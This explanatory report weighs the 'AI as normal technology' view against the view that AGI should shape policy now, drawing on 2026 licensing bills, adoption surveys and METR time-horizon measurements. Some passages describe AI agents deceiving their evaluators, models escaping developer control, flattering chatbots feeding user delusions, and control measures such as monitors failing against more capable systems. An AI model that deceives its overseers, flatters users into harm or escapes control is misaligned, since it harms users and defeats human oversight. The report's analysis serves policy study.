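# Whether AI policy should take AGI and its destabilising potential seriously

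## The question and its terms

AI policy is the set of laws, orders and contracts through which governments shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Much of the disagreement over particular measures stems from disagreement about what sort of technology AI is. Some expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which would mean that it matters a great deal but spreads over decades, and that existing institutions will be able to manage it. Others think that companies may soon build systems able to do most of the work human minds do, or far more, and that such systems could upset the balance of power between states, firms and citizens. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats the most urgent arguments in AI policy as arguments about whether AI is "normal". Governments have to act before this is settled. How much weight should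 they give now to the possibility of very powerful systems?

### One policy under two pictures

American politicians gave opposite answers in 2026 to the question of whether a company should need a licence before it builds or releases its most capable AI models. President Trump's executive order of June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before a broader release. Some of his officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed order, however, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

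In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would stop work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, and would then require any company building or selling advanced AI to get a charter from the department. Congress has not passed the bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain because a Republican remains in the White House.

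If AI is a technology like electricity, requiring a licence for it looks like a harmful mistake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who named this view "AI as normal technology" in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, class licences as a form of nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Export controls on chips are also nonproliferation, as are bans on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. Such limits leave fewer suppliers, and a weakness in one supplier's model becomes a weakness in every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They also object on the principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's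 freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

If one of the next few models could help someone bring down a government, or could escape its developer's control, having few developers would become an advantage, because officials can watch a handful of companies but not thousands. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds would no longer work, since they all assume that somebody can pay for the damage afterwards. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece of October 2026, bases its case for licensing on the point that nobody can pay for a catastrophe on that scale. Officials would be left with the power to stop a release beforehand.

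Narayanan and Kapoor write that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence while making the dangers of a normal technology worse, and that the open release of powerful models has the reverse effect. The merits of a licence therefore depend heavily on which kind of AI one expects, but also on how broadly legislators draft the power to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic sent to members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge of a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology could accept that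 test, but anyone expecting sudden leaps in capability may fear that the evidence needed to persuade a judge would come too late.

### The terms

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across the whole economy and that changes the economy over decades, as electricity and computing did. Technologies of this kind are "normal" in the sense used here. Calling AI normal is a claim about the pace of change and about human control, and it leaves open how large the change will eventually be. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". Thompson notes that normal technologies have produced financial bubbles, monopolies such as Standard Oil, lost livelihoods and, in meatpacking and coal mining, long periods of dangerous work before regulators caught up. Electricity transformed factories,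 but the gains took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around it.

That history depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by people and organisations, as opposed to its invention. A laboratory can invent a better model in a month, but hospitals, courts and armies may take years to change how they work because of it, if they change at all.

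This report uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two other definitions: a system that can do everything out of the box, without separately developed applications, and a single system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. They point out that what counts as AGI under the economic definition keeps changing, because people shift to work that machines can't yet do, and the list of valuable tasks changes with them. People can therefore agree about what existing machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but his remark is hard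 to assess without knowing which definition he had in mind.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. It means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field that matters for power. Legislators have already found it hard to keep the two separate. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released early in September, defined a superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which is more or less AGI. The bill they introduced three weeks later requires the system to exceed human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). That is still a lower bar than "far more capable", and it would make a system slightly better than people at most tasks illegal. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out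 the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is a test of danger rather than of general skill. President Trump told the United Nations in September that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", according to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), so in American official speech the phrase may now mean no more than advanced AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They prefer to speak of capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. The distinction is useful even to readers who reject their wider argument, because political stability depends on who has power, and a highly capable system has little of it if its owners give it no access to money, machinery or networks.

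"Destabilising" means able to quickly upset the arrangements that keep peace between states or keep power accountable within them. The Industrial Revolution crowded people into cities, made many of them work in terrible conditions and helped produce socialism, but this took generations, so institutions had some time to respond. Many people worry that AI could upset relations between states faster, because a country whose AI begins to improve itself might gain a lasting lead over every rival. For the domestic case, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* offers a hypothetical that doesn't require superintelligence, in which a president secretly gives one party's national committee access to the newest model before an election and denies it to the other.

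### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about whether AI is normal usually involve several questions: how capable AI will become, how fast its effects will arrive, how dangerous those effects will be, and who should decide what companies may build and how people may use it. Answering any one of these still leaves much open about the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they expect the effects to unfold at an ordinary pace. Forkast quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, as saying that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Weeks later, the US president told world leaders that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Together, the two statements imply that the stakes are extraordinary but the usual kind of regulation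 is right. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks a race will decide the world order may also think that a new regulator would cause their country to lose it.

AI can also be dangerous without being highly capable. Grossman (2026) argues in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI is causing widespread and multiplying problems, none of which involves a "digital demon". Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with much of this. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance, inequality and democratic backsliding deserve more attention than catastrophic scenarios, and they do not present these three problems as minor.

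Unlikely allies take the risks of advanced AI seriously but disagree about who should decide how to respond. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to depart from its default path. Sanders shares the alarm but wants the decision out of the industry's hands. Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation critical of the administration, accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a frontier model, but objects to any president holding that power alone. In June the Commerce Department had applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. Both the organisation and the Institute for Law & AI call the resulting practice licensing in all but name. The organisation proposes disclosure, judicial review and a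 possible congressional override, which are old constitutional safeguards, for a danger it considers new.

Separating the questions also shows which evidence bears on each. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, Thompson could point to average growth and unemployment under 5 per cent. Those figures support the view that AI's economic effects will be slow. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because a crippling cyberattack needs only one capable user. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so even readers they persuade will need another source on the balance of power between states.

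### Two meanings of alignment

Technical alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Whether that intent is lawful, or concerns anyone besides the developer, is a separate question.

Democratic alignment, short for alignment with democratic government, means that AI firms and systems answer to the lawful authority of an accountable state. It is separate from technical alignment, and either can exist without the other. A model that faithfully carries out the instructions of a company defying a valid court order is technically aligned but not democratically aligned. A company may also obey every statute and still sell a model that misreads what its users want. The qualifiers "lawful" and "accountable" are essential, because a firm that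 obeys an official who is exceeding his powers has not submitted to democratic government. Calling a proposal democratic does not establish that it meets this definition. OpenAI called its own proposal for federal rules "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that proposal provision by provision for Congress, which would have to judge it.

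Democratic alignment became a public dispute in 2026 because Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) fell out over the terms for supplying the company's AI for classified work. The export controls of June then showed that the executive could take a model away from the public without a new law. After that, people had to ask when a model's maker should obey the government, as well as whether the model would obey its maker.

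### The two views

Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view is that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects arrive gradually and that people and institutions can keep under control. New methods may appear suddenly, but they change little until someone turns them into products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Organisations hand over important decisions only to systems that have proved reliable in less important ones, and a growing share of human work consists of telling machines what to do and checking that they have done it. The serious dangers come from people who use AI for their own ends, and the best protection is a society with many centres of control and strong defences where attacks land. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently, but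 they think drastic controls designed for a superintelligence would do damage in the world they expect.

On the AGI-serious view, AGI is likely enough, and dangerous enough to political order, to count heavily in today's policy choices. Many who hold this view worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems and capabilities grow faster than institutions can respond. According to Thompson, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60 per cent. In *AI #195*, a newsletter from November 2026, Zvi wrote that systems able to do all remote work or to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that they also might not. For people who hold the AGI-serious view, even a modest probability is enough, because the harm could be irreversible and preparations are slow.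 They also need not believe that AGI would have hostile plans, because a government or company that alone controlled an obedient AGI could be just as hard to hold to account.

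## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their argument in April 2025 as what they called a worldview, and they left most replies to critics for later. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay still contains a chain of reasoning that a reader can accept or reject link by link:

1. A new AI method changes society only after four stages. Researchers invent it, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and use then spreads as workplaces, customs and laws adjust.
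2. Every stage has speed limits. They come from safety, from knowledge that nobody has written down and from the pace at which organisations change, and faster invention doesn't remove them.
3. Benefits and harms come mainly from the use of AI, so they arrive gradually even if invention is sudden.
4. An AI system has only the power that people give it, however capable it is, and organisations have reasons to hand over power slowly and with checks.
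5. People can therefore keep control of AI, and they have time to adapt to it.

The first three premises make the economic case, and the safety case rests mostly on the fourth. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide that the two cases barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other. In 2026, for example, Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly, but not that ordinary means could manage its dangers.

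The guide also says that the theory concerns what happens after a model exists, so readers should not count a disappointing model in its favour or a breakthrough against it. This makes the theory hard to refute with a test score, but researchers can still test it by measuring how fast firms adopt AI and which decisions they let it make.

### Why the later stages are slow

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-documented limit on AI adoption is safety. In earlier work they collected about 50 cases in which officials or companies use machine learning to predict what a person will do, such as commit another crime or mistreat a child, and act on the prediction. Most of these systems used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, on a few hand-picked variables, and they found none that used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting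 newer models to the difficulty of testing a complicated model for every situation in which people might use it.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests. But its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected the condition. In hospitals the tool missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This is good evidence that institutions should be cautious, but weaker evidence that they are, since hospitals used the tool with the flaw still in it.

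Self-driving cars show how safety can slow the development of AI products. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and within hours it was better than any human. Engineers improved driverless cars through a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which was then used to improve the technology. This took over two decades because a car's mistakes can kill people, so each round could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem the capability-reliability gap, meaning that a system that can do a task often can't do it reliably enough to work unsupervised.

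Much of what an organisation knows is also in its employees' heads. A developer who wants AI to do the work of a claims department has to learn how that department works, and may have to start again at the next insurer. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much of this knowledge companies can share. When AI needs new knowledge about people, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, someone has to run experiments on them, which societies restrict for good reasons.

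Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example of slow organisational change is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Productivity did not rise for nearly 40 years. The production lines that finally raised it also gave workers more autonomy and required different hiring and training. Each industry had to find the right arrangement by experiment, because nobody could have worked it out from the design of a motor.

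Narayanan and Kapoor relied on an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults said they used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work done with AI was about a quarter more productive. The researchers who ran the survey had pointed out that personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent of people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that computers were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing to try, and that a fair comparison would count hours of use.

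The 2025 guide makes this more precise by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. But the same example shows that a limit on the speed of diffusion can be easy to remove. When OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that selected the model automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to change their habits.

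### Why capability is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: more capable AI systems acquire more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unavoidable and focus on ensuring that powerful systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the first step, by preventing capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

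Narayanan and Kapoor draw most of their methods for controlling AI from older branches of engineering. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Operators can monitor it and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. Designers can follow the cybersecurity rule of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what its task requires, and can make actions reversible so that mistakes do less harm. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because they expect that person to end up approving decisions without checking them, or the firm to lose business to a less careful rival.

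Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will accept such restraints because badly controlled AI will usually be bad for business, and they again use driverless cars as their example. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that safety helped cause these outcomes and that regulators played a small but useful part.

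They acknowledge that social media went the other way. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, critics have blamed the feeds for many social ills, and neither markets nor regulators did much in response. The manufacturer of a crashed car is easy to identify, but researchers still dispute how feeds affect their users. The fourth premise is therefore strongest where harm is visible and easy to trace. Harms from chatbots used for companionship or advice look more like those from feeds. The guide itself lists AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot feeds a user's delusions, among effects that surprised most observers.

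Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI's abilities with those of people who have AI tools, not people working unaided. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where even a person with AI tools has nothing to add to the machine's play. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They apply the second prediction narrowly, discounting experiments in which participants merely say whether they believe a claim, or give up a £20 bonus to charity, because neither involves much sacrifice. A decisive test would mean talking people into harming themselves, which no ethics board would allow, so this part of the safety case relies on a prediction that will be difficult to check.

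### What the figures for 2026 show

The main official measure of business AI adoption in the United States is a Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. When the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share rose to 17.3 per cent. Under the new wording, it had reached 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Adoption is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 per cent in February to about 40 per cent in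 October.

Later readings are harder to interpret. After an executive order from President Trump, the Bureau began asking businesses on 19 October whether they used "Super Intelligence". The share that said they did not know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

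The share of firms using AI grew by about seven percentage points in eleven months. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI somewhere in the business by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. The OECD projects similar growth across its mostly rich member countries, with about 45 per cent of firms using AI by the end of the decade, up from 20.3 per cent in 2025 (Kommersant, *ИИ играет по-крупному*, 2026). In 2025, 54.6 per cent of firms used cloud computing, which Amazon had been selling since 2006. Measured by first use, AI is spreading faster than cloud computing did, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that diffusion has sped up now looks weaker.

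AI use is nonetheless spreading steadily, and firms can largely predict it. Around 9 per cent of firms said in early 2025 that they would be using AI by the middle of the year, and about that many were, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Over 20 per cent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the Census figure for late June was 21.7 per cent. More recent expectations may have been slightly too low. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the autumn readings were slightly higher.

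AI use has also grown faster outside work than at work, as one would expect if organisations are the bottleneck. Between August 2024 and November 2025, the share of Americans using generative AI outside work rose from 36 to 50 per cent, while the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33 to 41 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

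Other sources give much higher figures, mostly because they cover different firms and measure AI use differently. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but its data come from customers of the payments company Ramp, which are more digital than most firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms were actively using AI. The highest figure, 86 per cent, comes from small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

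Most users of AI use it lightly. Only 15 per cent of the Goldman Sachs group had fully integrated AI into their core operations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 57 per cent of adopting firms use AI in three or fewer business functions. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. That is under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, near the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted for American workers in 2024.

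The effects are correspondingly small. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. There is less evidence on profits, but it is more favourable. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44 per cent of small businesses called the financial impact positive and 27 per cent reported no impact so far. Frequent users were also much more likely to have growing revenue, but this may be because growing firms have more money and more reason to experiment with AI.

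Only 2 per cent of firms in the Census working paper reported cutting employment because of AI, and two thirds of users relied on it only to assist people with their tasks. These figures are reassuring, but firms that had spread AI across more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report cuts, so the low total may partly reflect how shallow most use still is. Employers can also shrink a workforce without dismissing anyone. In the PYMNTS survey, 26 per cent of firms had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off in response to AI, and roughly four times as many left a post unfilled as made layoffs. Counts of dismissals miss these other reductions, and young people looking for a first job would bear much of the impact.

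AI has gone furthest in software development. In October 2026 engineering departments accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could trace to a use, according to Inc. Russia, although their payments had fallen since a summer peak. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a June 2026 essay that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they had distinguished self-contained coding problems, at which AI excels, from real software engineering, where they judged its effect modest. On their account, producing more code is a gain early in the process. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it, release it and persuade people to use it, and a count of lines written doesn't measure those steps.

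Averages in the Ramp figures can also mislead, because a few firms spend far more than the rest. The median company spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1 per cent spent about $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that roughly 1 per cent of its customers provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the whole group. Spending understates the growth in use, because the average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21 per cent in a month. These numbers fit the normal-technology view well for most of the economy, but whether they settle the question depends on whether the typical firm matters more than the heaviest spenders.

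### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most conservative users of AI, such as courts and hospitals buying prediction tools. It argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace. People can work with a language model much as a lawyer works with a paralegal. They don't need a procurement committee or a training course, and many use one without telling their employer.

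The two sides differ widely over how doctors already use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but largely for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys clearly measured different practices. The Census working paper gives the AI Futures Project some support on the wider point that staff sometimes adopt AI before their employers do. It found that workers used AI in 23 per cent of firms, while only 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function.

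Hours of use may also be a poor guide to influence, because an adviser consulted for ten minutes before a major decision can matter more than an assistant who drafts emails all day. The AI Futures Project notes that a White House aide could have obtained a tariff formula in a single session with a chatbot. It suspects that something like this happened in 2025, because four popular models recommended much the same formula when asked. The government denied it, and the similarity proves little, but the general point doesn't depend on this example.

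The objection weakens the second premise less than it first appears to. Individuals can adopt AI quickly while factories and licensing laws stay the same, and the survey results on productivity are what one would expect if individuals had adopted AI and organisations had not yet changed around it. The objection does more damage to the fourth premise, which assumes that organisations test systems before trusting them. In 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot Grok, after which the bot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, then put it back, and millions of people went on consulting it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that answering questions on a social network is not a consequential task like flying an aircraft. But Grok became a source of facts for millions of people through use, without anyone deciding that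 it should and without passing the series of tests that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### A technology that acts

Critics doubt that we can learn much about controlling AI from the history of electric motors and computers, because an AI agent can pursue goals and a motor cannot. An agent can carry out a long task, choose among methods and, in some tests, deceive the people examining it.

The AI Futures Project contrasts ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. Someone protecting an email account can assume that the spam filter is not working against them and that no attacker will use a nation's resources to get in. An intelligence service can assume neither, so it checks its own staff's loyalty as well as locking its doors. The group accepts that auditing, monitoring and restricted access will work on AI of roughly human ability, and values them for the extra time they provide. It expects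 them to fail on much more capable systems, for which it sees no substitute for alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, test it as often as they like and use other AI systems to catch it lying. The defences around the model, such as financial controls and secure networks, don't depend on its honesty. This argument is persuasive as long as the overseers can understand what they are checking.

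The disagreement is therefore about how far AI can outperform people who have AI tools. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for a ceiling at the human level, and notes that the best political forecasters of 1980 would have done poorly compared with the expert teams and statistical tools that came later. The guide replies that this is Narayanan and Kapoor's own point, since better tools raise what people can do, and that raw computing speed doesn't give the kind of advantage in forecasting that it gives in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about forecasting, but their argument works only if the same is true of supervising AI, and they concede that in chess a human can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If checking an AI system's work became like chess in that respect, the human supervisor would add nothing, even in an organisation that had been careful at every step.

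### Attackers and defenders

A criminal gang can start using a new AI model without consulting a works council or getting a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, writing that an attacker need not go through "the slow process of organizational adoption". They say their case about misuse always rested on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can strengthen its defences.

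Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. For years, these tools have searched code at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and on balance software became safer. During the rough transition, though, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk this time.

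The concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. To defend itself, a hospital has to find money, hire people, replace old equipment and retrain staff, and this is the kind of organisational change that is slow according to the second premise. Attackers don't have to go through it. In this area, slow diffusion gives society no extra time to adapt and may be the reason it runs out of time. The economic case is unaffected, because it does not depend on attackers.

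### Risks that may turn out to be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could settle the question. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the uncertainty came from poor measurements, and better ones resolved it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the uncertainty about nuclear war different, because it comes from the unpredictability of events and more observation won't remove it.

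The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and undiscovered facts could settle that question too. Its members compare the argument with the early weeks of 2020, when some commentators thought it premature to prepare for a pandemic because the forecasts rested on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. They also point out, persuasively, that the erosion of social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor want taken seriously, is no better established than misalignment. Research might reduce a risk estimate to zero, which is a good reason to fund it but no reason to treat the risk as zero before the results arrive. Astronomers, for example, kept tracking the asteroid for as long as the estimated risk stood at 2 per cent.

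### AI companies as their own first customers

The most serious objection is that the companies that build AI can adopt it quickly. Their staff are expert users, few rules limit how they use their own models, and they can put a new model to work the day it is ready. When they use it for AI research, a single firm handles invention, product-building and adoption. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up its own development in this way until it produces superintelligence. In its account, the owners could then use the superintelligence to overcome other obstacles to AI's spread, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

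Narayanan and Kapoor expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but adds that continuous progress can still be too fast for anyone to keep up with. It also disputes the lesson drawn from driverless cars, which took two decades of data-gathering. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so those two decades may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns, and future systems may learn faster. Faster learning would shorten the time needed to build a capable driverless car, but would do less to shorten the time needed to convince regulators and insurers, who want to see a safety record.

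The guide's main reply is that many limits on AI lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Everyone involved knows the harm this delay does, and a lack of intelligence has never been the obstacle. The reply is more convincing for hospitals, courts and airports than for AI companies or the armed forces. The AI Futures Project counts the armed forces among the most important adopters, but Narayanan and Kapoor left them out of their analysis.

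Narayanan and Kapoor judged in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That is hard to reconcile with Clark's later estimate of a 60 per cent chance of it by 2028. In a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI came to improve itself. They also wrote that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong.

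## Whether AGI is likely enough and soon enough to matter now

In 2026 AI companies began publishing figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, and people who think AGI may be close now rely heavily on those figures. Their older argument extrapolates from a trend. The tasks that AI models can complete have grown longer at a roughly exponential rate, and if that continued for a few more years, models would be able to do much of what a research laboratory does. How strongly the trend supports this conclusion depends on exactly what people have measured.

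### Task length as a measure of ability

Ordinary benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that models reach near-maximum scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. Anthropic describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the benchmark was too easy to be useful.

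METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to get around the problem by expressing difficulty as human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then gets six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve on which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve can be written as

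p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty. It does not measure how long an agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does every task at the horizon behave like a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

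In March 2025, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. GPT-5.2 reached about six and a half hours that December, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the first and last of these figures are not strictly comparable, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, most results stayed within the old margins of error. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but on the January figures it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

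These numbers depend a good deal on the choice of a 50 per cent success rate. At 80 per cent, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to 1 hour 10 minutes, and most employers would want an even higher rate.

METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now complete almost all of METR's tasks. A few very long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve then determine the estimate. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of this kind. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones.

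The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to discount some of the earlier growth, but it explains little of the rise from 50 minutes to twelve hours, all of which happened above the 30-minute mark.

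### From clean tasks to real work

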